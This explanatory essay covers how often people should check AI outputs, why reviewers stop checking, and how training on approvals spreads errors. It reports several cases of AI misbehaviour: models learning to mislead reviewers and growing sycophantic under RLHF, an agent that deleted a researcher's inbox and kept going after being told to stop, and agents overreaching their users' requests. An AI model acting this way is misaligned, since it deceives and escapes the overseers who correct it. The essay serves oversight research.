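Random sampling gives a simple brief the same chance of a re-check as a difficult one. Suppose the desk accepts 100 briefs a month. Twenty are difficult because they cover companies that have restated their accounts, and 4% of these are wrong, compared with 0.25% of the other 80. Re-checking 20 briefs at random would find 0.16 errors on average, while re-checking the 20 difficult ones would find 0.64.

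Re-checking a difficult brief saves 32 minutes on average, while re-checking an ordinary one saves only 2. The desk should therefore re-check every difficult brief. It should also re-check an ordinary brief that supports a takeover bid, because if a missed error there would take a hundred times as long as usual to deal with, the re-check would save 200 minutes on average.

Reviewers can use the same idea to choose which parts of an output to check. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) divided the review of a scientific paper into ten aspects and had an AI model assess all of them. Their method uses human judgments on the aspects that most affect the final score and remain most uncertain after the AI's assessments. On about 3,400 conference papers, it predicted final scores about as well as full human review did, using 20–30% of the human information. For the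 analyst, this would mean checking an unusual debt figure before checking the company's founding date.

The desk may not know which briefs are risky, but an AI reviewer could give each one a score. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* uses such scores in its rule for whether to accept, reject or check an answer, and its algorithm adjusts the rule's two thresholds as it runs. When a check reveals a wrong answer, the algorithm raises the upper threshold if the answer scored above it and lowers the threshold slightly if the answer scored below. The steps are sized to balance out when a chosen share $\alpha$ of wrong answers score above the threshold.

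$\alpha$ limits the share of all wrong answers that the system accepts unchecked, which is different from the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If 5% of answers are wrong and $\alpha$ is 10%, up to about 0.5% of all answers are wrong and go out unchecked. A similar rule limits the share of all correct answers that the system rejects unchecked.

These limits hold for any stream of questions and any scores, however poor, but only up to a margin that shrinks as evidence accumulates. With a step size of 0.05, 95% confidence and random checks on a tenth of the answers outside the middle range, the margin is still about 14 percentage points after 5,000 wrong answers. At a 5% error rate, the desk would need 100,000 drafts to produce that many wrong answers. In the experiments, the algorithm did much better than the guarantee, and error rates settled close to their targets.

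On small Sudoku puzzles, checking every move solved 44.2% of puzzles with 5.32 checks per puzzle. The algorithm solved 43.1% with 2.87 checks, and relying on scores alone solved 33.6%. The algorithm saved less on the hardest maths problems, where the scores separated right and wrong answers less well. It got 60% of these problems right with 2 checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8 checks. The conclusive checks used known solutions, so these results don't account for errors that human reviewers would miss.

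An AI reviewer's high score can also be misleading, even when repeated. In *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, Cho and Sun (2026) had one model answer questions about financial reports and another score the answers over ten rounds of revision. They allowed up to 5% of the answers released without human review to be wrong. Releasing an answer after five consecutive scores of at least 0.95 allowed 76.9% of questions to skip human review, but 5.72% of the released answers were wrong.

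Cho and Sun instead used experts' judgments to determine which scores were high enough. With 1,000 judgments, their method released 2.5% of answers on average, because there was usually too little evidence to release any. With 5,000, it released 24.17%, and about 1.2% of those were wrong. If each judgment took five minutes, 5,000 would take about 417 hours, and the organisation would recover that time only after nearly 21,000 further questions. An organisation that already reviews everything could collect most of these judgments with little extra work.

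### Where to check a long task

AI agents may take dozens of actions before they produce a result, so users also have to decide when to check during the task. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched eight people supervise agents that asked for confirmation only at the end. When the result looked wrong, they usually went through the steps from the beginning to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest.

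Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a model. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step $i$ and will next check at step $j$. Leaving out the time spent explaining the correction, which doesn't affect where to check, the expected time still needed is

$$T(i,j) = t_c + P_{ij}V(j) + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} F_m\big[(m-i)t_d + (j-m+1)t_r + V(m-1)\big]$$

Here $t_c$ is the time to confirm a result, $t_d$ the time to inspect one step and $t_r$ the time to redo one. $P_{ij}$ is the chance that every step from $i+1$ to $j$ is right, and $F_m$ is the chance that the first error is at step $m$. $V(k)$ is the shortest expected time from step $k$ to the end. A program works backwards from the last step and finds, for each step, the best one to check next.

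Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 participants and simulated agents that shopped online, edited images or played a cooking game. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps, each with an assumed reliability of 87.5% to 93%. Participants took an average of 229 seconds with the scheduled checks, 13.54% less than the 265 seconds they took with one check at the end. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks.

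Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29% when the agent made an early error and about 2% when it made one midway, but added 4.5% when the error came late. Each comparison used two runs with an error in the same place, so the 13.54% saving doesn't account for the time extra checks waste when the agent gets everything right. With these reliabilities, the agent would get everything right in about a third of runs, so the average saving in real use would probably be smaller.

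Checks become less frequent as agents become more reliable. In a simulated 16-step task, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step when each step was at most 70% reliable. The number of checks fell quickly above 80%, and at 99% only the final one remained. If a few steps were much less reliable than the others, the best schedule had more checks around them.

Participants were poor judges of where checks were needed. Many thought the shopping task was trivial and expected few checks, although it had the least reliable steps of the three tasks. The number of checks seems to matter more than their exact positions, since in simulations the model did only slightly better than checks placed randomly at the best rate.

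The model accounts only for time, so it could leave an irreversible action unchecked if the agent was reliable enough. Zhou and colleagues suggest studying mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy. The user should make these checks before the agent acts, since checking afterwards can't undo a sent email or a deleted file.

### Why outputs that look safe still need random checks

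If the desk re-checks only difficult briefs, it can't tell whether the others are still safe. The algorithm in *When to Trust the Cheap Check* would have the same problem if it never checked high-scoring answers. Scores could drift upwards until it accepted almost everything, with no evidence that anything was wrong. The algorithm therefore sends a small random share of high-scoring and low-scoring answers for a conclusive check.

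Suppose the desk re-checks all 240 difficult briefs in a year and a random tenth of the 960 ordinary ones. It finds 8 errors in the difficult briefs and 1 in the 96 ordinary ones it re-checks. Each ordinary brief had a one-in-ten chance of a re-check, so that error represents about 10 among all 960. Full review would therefore have found about 18 errors in 1,200 briefs, or 1.5%. Dividing the 9 errors found by the 336 briefs re-checked would give 2.7%, because difficult briefs are overrepresented. Dividing only the 8 errors in difficult briefs by 1,200 would give 0.7%.

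The desk therefore has to record which re-checks were random. *CARE* (2026), which covers customer-service agents, describes an inspection system that keeps separate queues and totals for different kinds of inspection, so that nobody mistakes the result of a targeted search for the overall error rate.

The random sample also has to be large enough. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), experts checked an AI model's decisions about data from clinical trials. They agreed with 35 of the 40 decisions in which the model was least confident, and with all 24 decisions sampled at random from the rest. This suggests the confidence scores were informative, but finding no errors in 24 decisions is still compatible with an error rate of nearly 12%.

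Without random checks of accepted outputs, an estimate can look more certain than it is. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) tested a method for totaling amounts of money in administrative records, in which a rule accepted some AI labels and people read a sample of the rest. In 3 of 30 trials at the looser setting, the rule accepted every label, so nobody read anything and the calculated uncertainty was zero, even though the accepted labels could contain errors.

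Random checks can also encourage people to stay careful. Lawyers use a similar method when they sample documents that software has discarded as irrelevant.

### Events that should restart checking

Sampling can take months to reveal a change. If the error rate jumped to 5%, re-checking one brief in ten would find the first error after 250 briefs on average, or about 12 weeks. The desk shouldn't wait for sampling to find an error when it already knows something relevant has changed.

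The desk should return to full review after a model update or a major change in the system's instructions, tools or data sources, because the clean record covers only the old version. It can save some time by running the new version on briefs that analysts have already checked and looking first at the figures that have changed. It still needs to check new briefs, since the old ones may not include the cases that the new version gets wrong.

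When the AI takes on a new kind of task, only that kind needs full review. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) examined 60 AI-written simulation programs that lacked a rule for an uncommon situation. An acceptance test passed 25 and failed 35, depending entirely on whether the test happened to include that situation.

When a brief is put to a higher-stakes use, a missed error would do more harm, but errors are no more likely. An analyst should therefore re-check that brief, but the desk has no new reason to re-check the others.

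When someone finds an error downstream, the desk should correct it and look for the same fault in other briefs. It doesn't always need to return to full review. If 0.2% of accepted briefs are wrong, the desk should expect about two errors in 1,000 briefs, so one complaint in a year is no sign that the system has got worse. Five or more errors would happen only about 5% of the time at that rate, and would be a good reason to restart full review. The desk should restart at a lower number if it thinks users notice only some of the errors.

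### How far back to look

If the desk knows when a fault began, such as the date of a model update, it should re-check outputs back to that date. Otherwise, it has to use its earlier clean checks to estimate how far back the fault could have begun.

Derman, Johns and Lieberman, in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, changed what inspectors do after finding a defective item in a sample. Hryniewicz explains that inspectors check one random item from each block of $1/f$ items. If it is defective, they reject the whole block in one version of the plan and check the rest of it in another. With $f$ at 10%, the desk would check the other nine briefs in the block under the second version. This is reasonable for isolated errors, but a fault in the AI system may have started long before that block.

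Zhou and colleagues' model goes back to the last step the user verified and searches forward from there. This works if verifying a step shows that everything before it was right. A clean re-check of one brief shows much less about earlier briefs, especially if the fault affects only a few of them.

Suppose a fault affects half of all briefs and a re-check of an affected brief finds it 80% of the time. While the fault was present, each re-check had a 40% chance of finding it, so six in a row would be clean less than 5% of the time. If the desk re-checks one brief in ten, it can look back through its records until it reaches six clean re-checks in a row, which cover about 60 briefs, and be fairly confident that the fault began later. If the fault affects only 5% of briefs, the desk needs 74 clean re-checks in a row, which cover about 740 briefs. If the usual re-check could never have found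 the fault, clean results provide no evidence about when it began.

Re-checking often takes less time than the original review because people know which error to look for. If the AI system sometimes mistakenly uses last year's debt figure, an analyst might check that one number in a minute and catch 95% of such errors. The break-even error rate would then be about 0.1% instead of 0.625%, so the desk should look further back than it would with a full re-check.

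If a program can do the check, the desk can run it on every brief it has kept. *Plumbline* (2026) describes a system for validating language model training that works this way. When a human reviewer accepts a new check, the next version of the system applies it to the stored records. An organisation can do this only if it keeps the outputs and the evidence needed to check them.

When estimating the harm from a missed error in an old brief, reviewers should count only what someone can still prevent. A two-year-old brief may be worth reopening if the firm's valuation model still uses its debt figure, but last week's brief may not be if the committee has already rejected the deal.

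## When reviewers stop in practice

Reviewers can stop checking without deciding to. Suppose the analyst still opens every brief and clicks "accept", but after months of correct figures barely compares the figures with the filings. The briefs they accept may then be almost as likely to be wrong as unchecked ones.

Fading attention is worse than an open decision to stop. The head of the desk would know about such a decision and could switch to sampled review, but when the analyst's attention fades, the records still show that the desk checks everything. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repeated approval requests wear down people's scrutiny until review becomes reflexive, and warns that this can happen long before anything visibly fails.

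### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic, an AI company, has tested how well people supervise Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude Code used to ask most users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. In August 2026 Anthropic made *auto mode* the default on most of its plans. In this mode, a classifier (an AI model that sorts actions into safe and risky) decides instead of the user.

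Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid professional testers. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for.

143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command, while the classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. People blocked about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

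Fading attention explains only some of the missed commands. Testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so they would still have missed most of them if their attention had never faded. Tiredness may not explain all of the decline either, because people who click through prompts quickly may be more likely to reach 50 prompts.

The testers would also have added little as a second check, raising the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. They caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked (15%). The commands that got past the classifier were probably harder for people to recognise too.

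In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This figure alone doesn't show that they are careless, because most commands are harmless. In the running example, an analyst who finds 80% of errors also accepts 96% of drafts. Anthropic notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, which suggests they check some requests more carefully than others. But people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and they seldom have a preference about a routine command.

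There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% figure to other kinds of review. Anthropic sells the automated alternative and published the study to explain why it was changing the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had no files of their own to lose. A permission prompt also interrupts people who are trying to do something else, whereas the analyst opens a finished brief to judge it.

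The classifier may also do worse on real mistakes. In Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude Code attempted in real sessions. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic concedes there that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action, and in August it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

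Other experiments have found that people catch more than 13.6%, though far from everything. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed finished AI-drafted messages of the kind they might really send to patients. They caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who were asked to approve or refuse each action blocked 59.6% of these seven. The prompts were few and in plain language, and more than a third deserved a refusal. Some of the seven actions were fairly harmless, and participants may have welcomed them. In the group that saw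 every prompt, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

### Automatic approval and interruptions

Many Claude Code users have explicitly chosen to stop approving every action. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts altogether.

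In an Anthropic study from February 2026, new users let Claude Code run without approving any individual actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it for hundreds of sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces the study.

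Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users watch the agent work and step in when something looks wrong instead of approving every step. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that these users interrupt more during complex tasks. Supervising this way could be a better use of their time, since it saves them from approving dozens of harmless commands.

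The same numbers are also consistent with users becoming less careful. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the rise in interruptions as small. Four more interruptions per hundred turns may be a poor substitute for looking at every action. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, on which the agent needs more correction, so they could interrupt more often while missing a larger share of its mistakes.

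Anthropic's February data are good evidence that people hand over more decisions as they gain experience, but weak evidence of how well they supervise the rest. Counting interruptions doesn't measure how many errors people missed. Planting errors in the sessions of new and experienced users would be a better test.

Supervising by exception also works only if people can recognise an exception in time. Most of Anthropic's testers didn't recognise a dangerous command even when a prompt showed it to them. The agent also may not stop when told to. In a case Yan describes, a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox and continued after an instruction to stop.

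### Why people miss rare errors

People miss more errors when errors are rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or normal. When only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of them on average, a much larger share than when such cells were common. Taking the majority answer of seven students seemed to raise the miss rate slightly, because a majority vote amplifies a mistake that most people make.

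This is partly sensible, because when abnormal cells are rare, someone who wants to be right as often as possible should demand stronger evidence before calling a cell abnormal. But the analyst should try to waste as little time as possible, rather than to be right as often as possible. Missing a wrong debt figure wastes 1,000 minutes, while clearing up a false alarm may waste only a few, so the analyst should flag a figure even when it is probably right.

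If the same effect applies to AI outputs, making a system more accurate could make its reviewers less likely to catch the remaining errors. Suppose the developer halves the error rate of the drafts from 5% to 2.5%, and the analyst's detection probability falls from 80% to 60% because errors are rarer. Then 1% of all drafts still go out wrong, even though the analyst spends as long on each one. The effect is probably weaker for figures than for cells, since a number that doesn't match the filing is much less ambiguous than a blurry image. It would matter more for judgments such as whether a summary is misleading.

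Epping and colleagues also tested a remedy with 290 people on a platform for labelling medical images. In every group, 20% of the images that needed labels showed cancerous cells. These were mixed with feedback images, for which people learned the right answer immediately after responding. When 20% of the feedback images were cancerous, people missed roughly 35–40% of the cancerous cells among the images that needed labels. When half were, people missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

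The head of the desk could try something similar by planting more errors than occur naturally and immediately telling analysts which ones they missed. The planted errors would then help keep analysts alert as well as measure how alert they are. But nobody in this experiment was reviewing AI-written work, so the desk would have to test whether the method works for that too.

### Believing that a system is better than it is

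A reviewer can pay full attention and still stop too early because their estimate of the error rate is wrong. Lijo isolated this cause in the experiment on AI reviewers, which is not direct evidence about people. The reviewer's instructions counted each figure looked up as 3 minutes of work and each missed error as 10 hours lost, so checking all nine figures in a brief was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

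The actual rate was 30%, but Lijo told the reviewer it was 3%. The reviewer then checked nothing in 29 of the 40 briefs. Based on the figures in the instructions, skipping lookups saved 21 minutes per brief but lost 135 minutes per brief to undetected errors, which remained in 22.5% of briefs.

Skipping the check would have been right if the 3% had been true, so the reviewer wasn't careless. It corrected every error that its lookups revealed and missed only errors it had never looked for. Warning it didn't help much. Lijo repeated the test with an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, and in 26 of 40 reviews the reviewer called the 3% unverified and then checked nothing.

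Lijo compares this with an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which management consultants worked on a problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them got the right answer. Those who had GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60.0% got it right. They may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or they may have put in little effort because no real client depended on the answer. The published data aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

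People's accounts of their own habits also suggest high trust. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* cites a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees trusted AI output without checking it. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) tested an AI tool for literature reviews, and 22 of 63 participants said they would accept its summaries without further checks, although they had used it only briefly. Participants who expected the tool to save more time were somewhat more willing to accept its summaries unchecked. The participants were stating intentions, and people may check more when their own name is on the review.

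### When someone else bears the loss

A reviewer who knows the true error rate may still stop too early if most of the loss falls on others. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, describe someone who can either accept an AI system's answer or work out their own. A person who thinks only of their own rewards and effort will accept the AI's answer if

$$P_{AI} \ge P_H - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma + \beta}$$

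Here $P_{AI}$ is the chance that the AI is right and $P_H$ the chance that the person would be right. Working out an answer takes effort worth $\lambda$. The person gains $\gamma$ if the final answer is right and loses $\beta$ if it is wrong.

Suppose the analyst would get a difficult figure right 95% of the time by spending 5 minutes working it out, while the AI gets it right 90% of the time. If a wrong answer leaves the analyst 1,000 minutes worse off than a right one, they should accept the AI's figure only if it is at least 94.5% likely to be right, so they should do the work themselves. If a wrong answer leaves them only 50 minutes worse off, because the committee bears the rest of the loss, the threshold falls to 85%. The analyst will then accept the AI's figure, even though their own would be more reliable and the firm would gain from the extra work.

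An analyst who bears only a tenth of the loss from a missed error would rather skip even the first check, although each skipped check loses an average of 35 minutes when everyone's time is counted. Managers can make this worse if they notice how quickly analysts accept briefs but rarely trace an error back to the person who missed it.

Holstein and colleagues tested whether bonuses help. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs, with an AI suggestion for each. One group earned 6p for every correct answer. A second earned 3p per correct answer, plus another 3p if they had solved the image themselves. A third also earned 3p per correct answer, plus a 6p bonus for solving images themselves, but only when the AI's confidence was low.

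| Payment | AI suggestions accepted outright | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 50.5% | 64.3% |
| Bonus on every image | 13.0% | 63.2% |
| Bonus only when the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% |

The bonus on every image cut reliance the most but slightly lowered accuracy. Participants in that group often chose to "solve" an image and then gave the AI's answer, and some admitted doing so for the money. The targeted bonus raised accuracy by only one percentage point overall, but by about seven points on images where people tend to do better than the AI. People who received it finished fewer images and found the task more demanding.

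If the head of the desk paid analysts for every re-check they recorded, the analysts would probably record more re-checks without finding many more errors. Paying them for each error they find would be better. An analyst who bears a tenth of the loss would need a reward worth 25 minutes per error found to make the first check worthwhile, and 500 minutes for the second. Large rewards would tempt analysts to flag trivial discrepancies, so someone else should decide which discrepancies count as errors.

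### Whether supervising AI makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the way companies design AI agents wears down the people who supervise them. Users must do their own work while judging a stream of actions that arrives faster than they can follow. Most of these actions are fine, so users start approving them by habit and lose track of what the agent is doing. They also practise the underlying work less. When the agent makes a serious mistake, they may not be paying enough attention to notice it, or may lack the skill to fix it. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation, because operators become less prepared to take over as machines become able to do more.

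The decline within Anthropic's sessions supports the claim about habitual approval, but the claim that people lose their skills over months or years is harder to establish. Mitchell and colleagues offer no new data and rely partly on developers' accounts of their own boredom and an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. A stronger test would follow the same reviewers over time and measure how many planted errors they catch.

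Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people must authorise in the middle of a long plan. This is a reason to expect people to adapt more slowly, but it doesn't show that they won't adapt.

Some of their remedies require deliberate effort when the reviewer decides. For example, the analyst could look up the debt figure in the filing and write it down before seeing the one in the brief, so that she can't approve the figure without opening the filing. Buçinca and colleagues found in experiments that such measures reduce over-reliance on AI, but that people rate them as less useful than tools that let them work quickly. Developers therefore have little commercial reason to add them.

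Other remedies reduce the number of decisions so that people can give each one more attention. In Yan's study, one group set standing rules in advance to allow, refuse or ask about each kind of action, which cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. The share of overreaching actions this group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group that decided on every action. Participants with rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but they approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who saw every prompt. Yan assigned some later recruits only to the group with rules, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but the result doesn't support the idea that fewer prompts are enough to make people careful.

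Mitchell and colleagues also recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. Breaks might prevent the decline that Anthropic saw during long sessions, but they wouldn't help a tester understand why a command was dangerous, which requires knowing the work well. Organisations can also drop targets for the number of outputs reviewed and choose reviewers who don't benefit from an approval. Both changes follow from the incentive problem, although Mitchell and colleagues don't test them.

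Organisations can also monitor the reviewers. If review times fall while approval rates stay the same, reviewers may have stopped reading, or they may have become quicker or learned which parts of a brief tend to be wrong. Planting errors in the briefs is a clearer test. An analyst who still finds 80% of planted errors will miss two in a row only 4% of the time, while one who now finds only 20% will do so 64% of the time. Two misses in a row are a good reason to give the analyst a break or a different task. Even a careful analyst will eventually miss two in a row, so managers shouldn't treat this as proof of poor work. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results to evaluate performance.

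## What stopping does to a system that learns from approval

If the developer trains the AI system on the desk's approvals, accepting a wrong brief can also cause later losses, because training makes similar briefs more likely.

### How an approval becomes a reward

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, uses approvals in a very direct way. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how the company trains on those key presses:

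1. The model shows a suggestion, and the programmer accepts or rejects it.
2. The company converts the response into a number called a *reward*. In Jain's simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0.
3. A training program adjusts the model so that it produces more of what earned high rewards and less of what earned low ones.
4. Cursor releases the adjusted model and collects new responses, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

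None of these steps tests whether the suggestion is right. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of the method in which pressing Tab counts as acceptance and ten seconds without pressing it counts as rejection. A programmer who accepts a line of code and finds a bug in it a week later has already rewarded the model for writing it. Cursor's new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, which shows that programmers liked the suggestions more but not that the code had fewer bugs.

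Many developers also use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of outputs and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict which ones they prefer. Developers then train the main model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This can spread a reviewer's mistake to outputs that nobody has looked at. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a preference for fluent but wrong answers as a common error in these comparisons.

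If the developer of the brief-writing system used Jain's rewards, a correct brief would earn 0.75, and one with a miscopied figure that the analyst always catches would earn −0.25. A brief with an outdated figure, which the company corrected in a later filing that the analyst never opens, would also earn 0.75. Six of the 50 wrong drafts in every 1,000 had this kind of error. If training got rid of the other 44, the system's error rate would fall from 5% to 0.6%, and 6 errors would escape instead of 10.

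That would be a real improvement, but the analyst's chance of catching an error would have fallen from 80% to zero. The desk could then collect 598 clean re-checks, or ten times as many, without learning anything about the remaining errors.

### When training makes hidden errors more common

Training can also increase the number of hidden errors, if wrong outputs earn more than right ones. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this for sycophancy, which is the tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but their first results cover any behaviour. They model training as a reweighting of the outputs the model already produces:

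$$\pi_\beta(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ is the chance of output $y$ before training, $r(y)$ is its reward and $\beta$ is the strength of training. When training is weak, a behaviour becomes more common if outputs that show it have a higher average reward than outputs that don't.

Suppose a company has restated its debt and the system can't find the new figure. It could leave a gap and flag the problem, which makes work for the analyst, or fill in the old figure. If 10% of such briefs contain the old figure, and these score 0.5 higher than the others, training with $\beta = 2$ multiplies the odds of the old figure by $e$, or about 2.7. The share of briefs containing the old figure rises from 10% to 23%.

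Neither the system nor anyone else has to intend to deceive for this to happen. The training program only reinforces what earned more reward. The effect is small if the model almost never produces the behaviour before training, because there is little to reinforce. When training is strong, average rewards can mislead, since a few flawed outputs with very high rewards may outweigh many that score badly. Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried.

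Something similar happened to ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards. The model became noticeably more sycophantic, validating people's doubts and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI believes the ratings and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

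Before the launch, the model did well in most tests, and users in a small trial liked it, though some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it within days. The trial was a poor safeguard because it measured user approval, which OpenAI had partly trained the model to get.

The best-known experiment on this problem is Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models on rewards meant to resemble human judgments, then asked 45 people to judge the answers. People had three minutes to check an answer about a long text and ten minutes to check a program. Training raised approval by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points but barely improved correctness. People also accepted many more wrong answers:

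| Task | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward specific to the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People spent about as much time on the trained models' answers as on the original models' answers, so they weren't checking less. For programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly written simple tests. Some of the resulting wrong programs passed every test the reviewers wrote. They were also harder to read.

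These figures are much weaker evidence than they look. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports serious faults found by examining the code. In the question-answering task, training cut the texts so short that 86–88% of examples didn't contain enough information to find the answer. The reward model didn't receive the text, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right.

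Chandna and colleagues fixed these faults in one of the three settings and switched to a newer model. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell. When they put the faults back but kept the newer model, that pattern was still absent, although accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't repeat the human study, and they don't dispute that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

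Wen and colleagues' figures are a poor guide to how much ordinary RLHF misleads people, but they may be better evidence about approvals from reviewers who have stopped checking. A reward model that scores an argument without seeing the source text is like an analyst who accepts a brief without opening the filing. Training on that model's scores produced answers that fooled people who did have the text.

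### Errors in data that people had approved

Approved data can contain many errors even if training does nothing to hide them. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to find mistakes in AI-written code. OpenAI also ran it on a large set of ChatGPT training data that a human reviewer had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person looked at the answer and the criticism together. In 24% of these cases, that person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating.

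When a second person reviewed "flawless" answers without the critic, they gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. This doesn't show that the critic made people four times as good at finding errors, because the 24% rate with the critic applies only to answers it had flagged, which were probably worse than average. Critics also sometimes invent problems that could mislead a reviewer. But McAleese and colleagues still found hundreds of errors in answers that training would otherwise have treated as perfect.

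More recent work raises doubts about the approvals themselves. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped the texts that people had said they preferred, and people failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Wu also found that when half of a reward model's labels were corrupted, choosing the outputs with the highest scores was no better than choosing at random. The scores still rose as the reward model had more outputs to choose from, so a developer who watched only the scores would have thought the outputs were improving.

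*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 3.6% of the labels in one public set of human preferences are wrong, and 39% in another. Some of these labels may reflect reasonable disagreement about which of two answers is better. A debt figure is either right or wrong, so approvals of briefs are probably more reliable than these preference labels.

### Re-checking old labels or labelling new examples

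A developer can use reviewers' time to re-check old labels or to label new examples. *Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) studied this choice for systems that sort items into two classes.

Suppose reviewers judge whether AI summaries are misleading, and each is right 70% of the time. With 300 judgments, the developer could label 300 summaries once each, and about 90 labels would be wrong. Or three people could judge each of 100 summaries, with the majority deciding the label. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

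$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$$

so about 22 of the 100 labels would be wrong. The share of wrong labels falls from 30% to 22%, but the developer has only a third as many examples.

Whether relabelling is worthwhile depends on how much the system would still gain from new examples. In one of Sheng and colleagues' tests, on classifying mushrooms, relabelling worked better when labels were 60% accurate and there were already 100 examples, while new examples worked better when labels were 80% accurate and there were only 50. Relabelling is also more worthwhile when new examples are expensive to prepare.

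Accuracy depends on which labels people re-check. Across 12 data sets with 60% accurate labels, relabelling every example in turn gave an average accuracy of 73.7%. Concentrating on examples where both the existing labels and the system's predictions were uncertain raised it to 79.5%. Choosing the examples with the most disagreement did worse in the long run than relabelling every example in turn, because it kept returning to a few contested examples and never revisited those where everyone had agreed on the wrong answer.

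Later studies mostly support re-checking when labels are poor. *ActiveLab* (2023) found that combining relabelling with new labels did at least as well as new labels alone at every error rate it tested, and calls relabelling vital when more than 20% of labels are wrong. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs barely improved a reward model, whereas adding curated ones improved it steadily.

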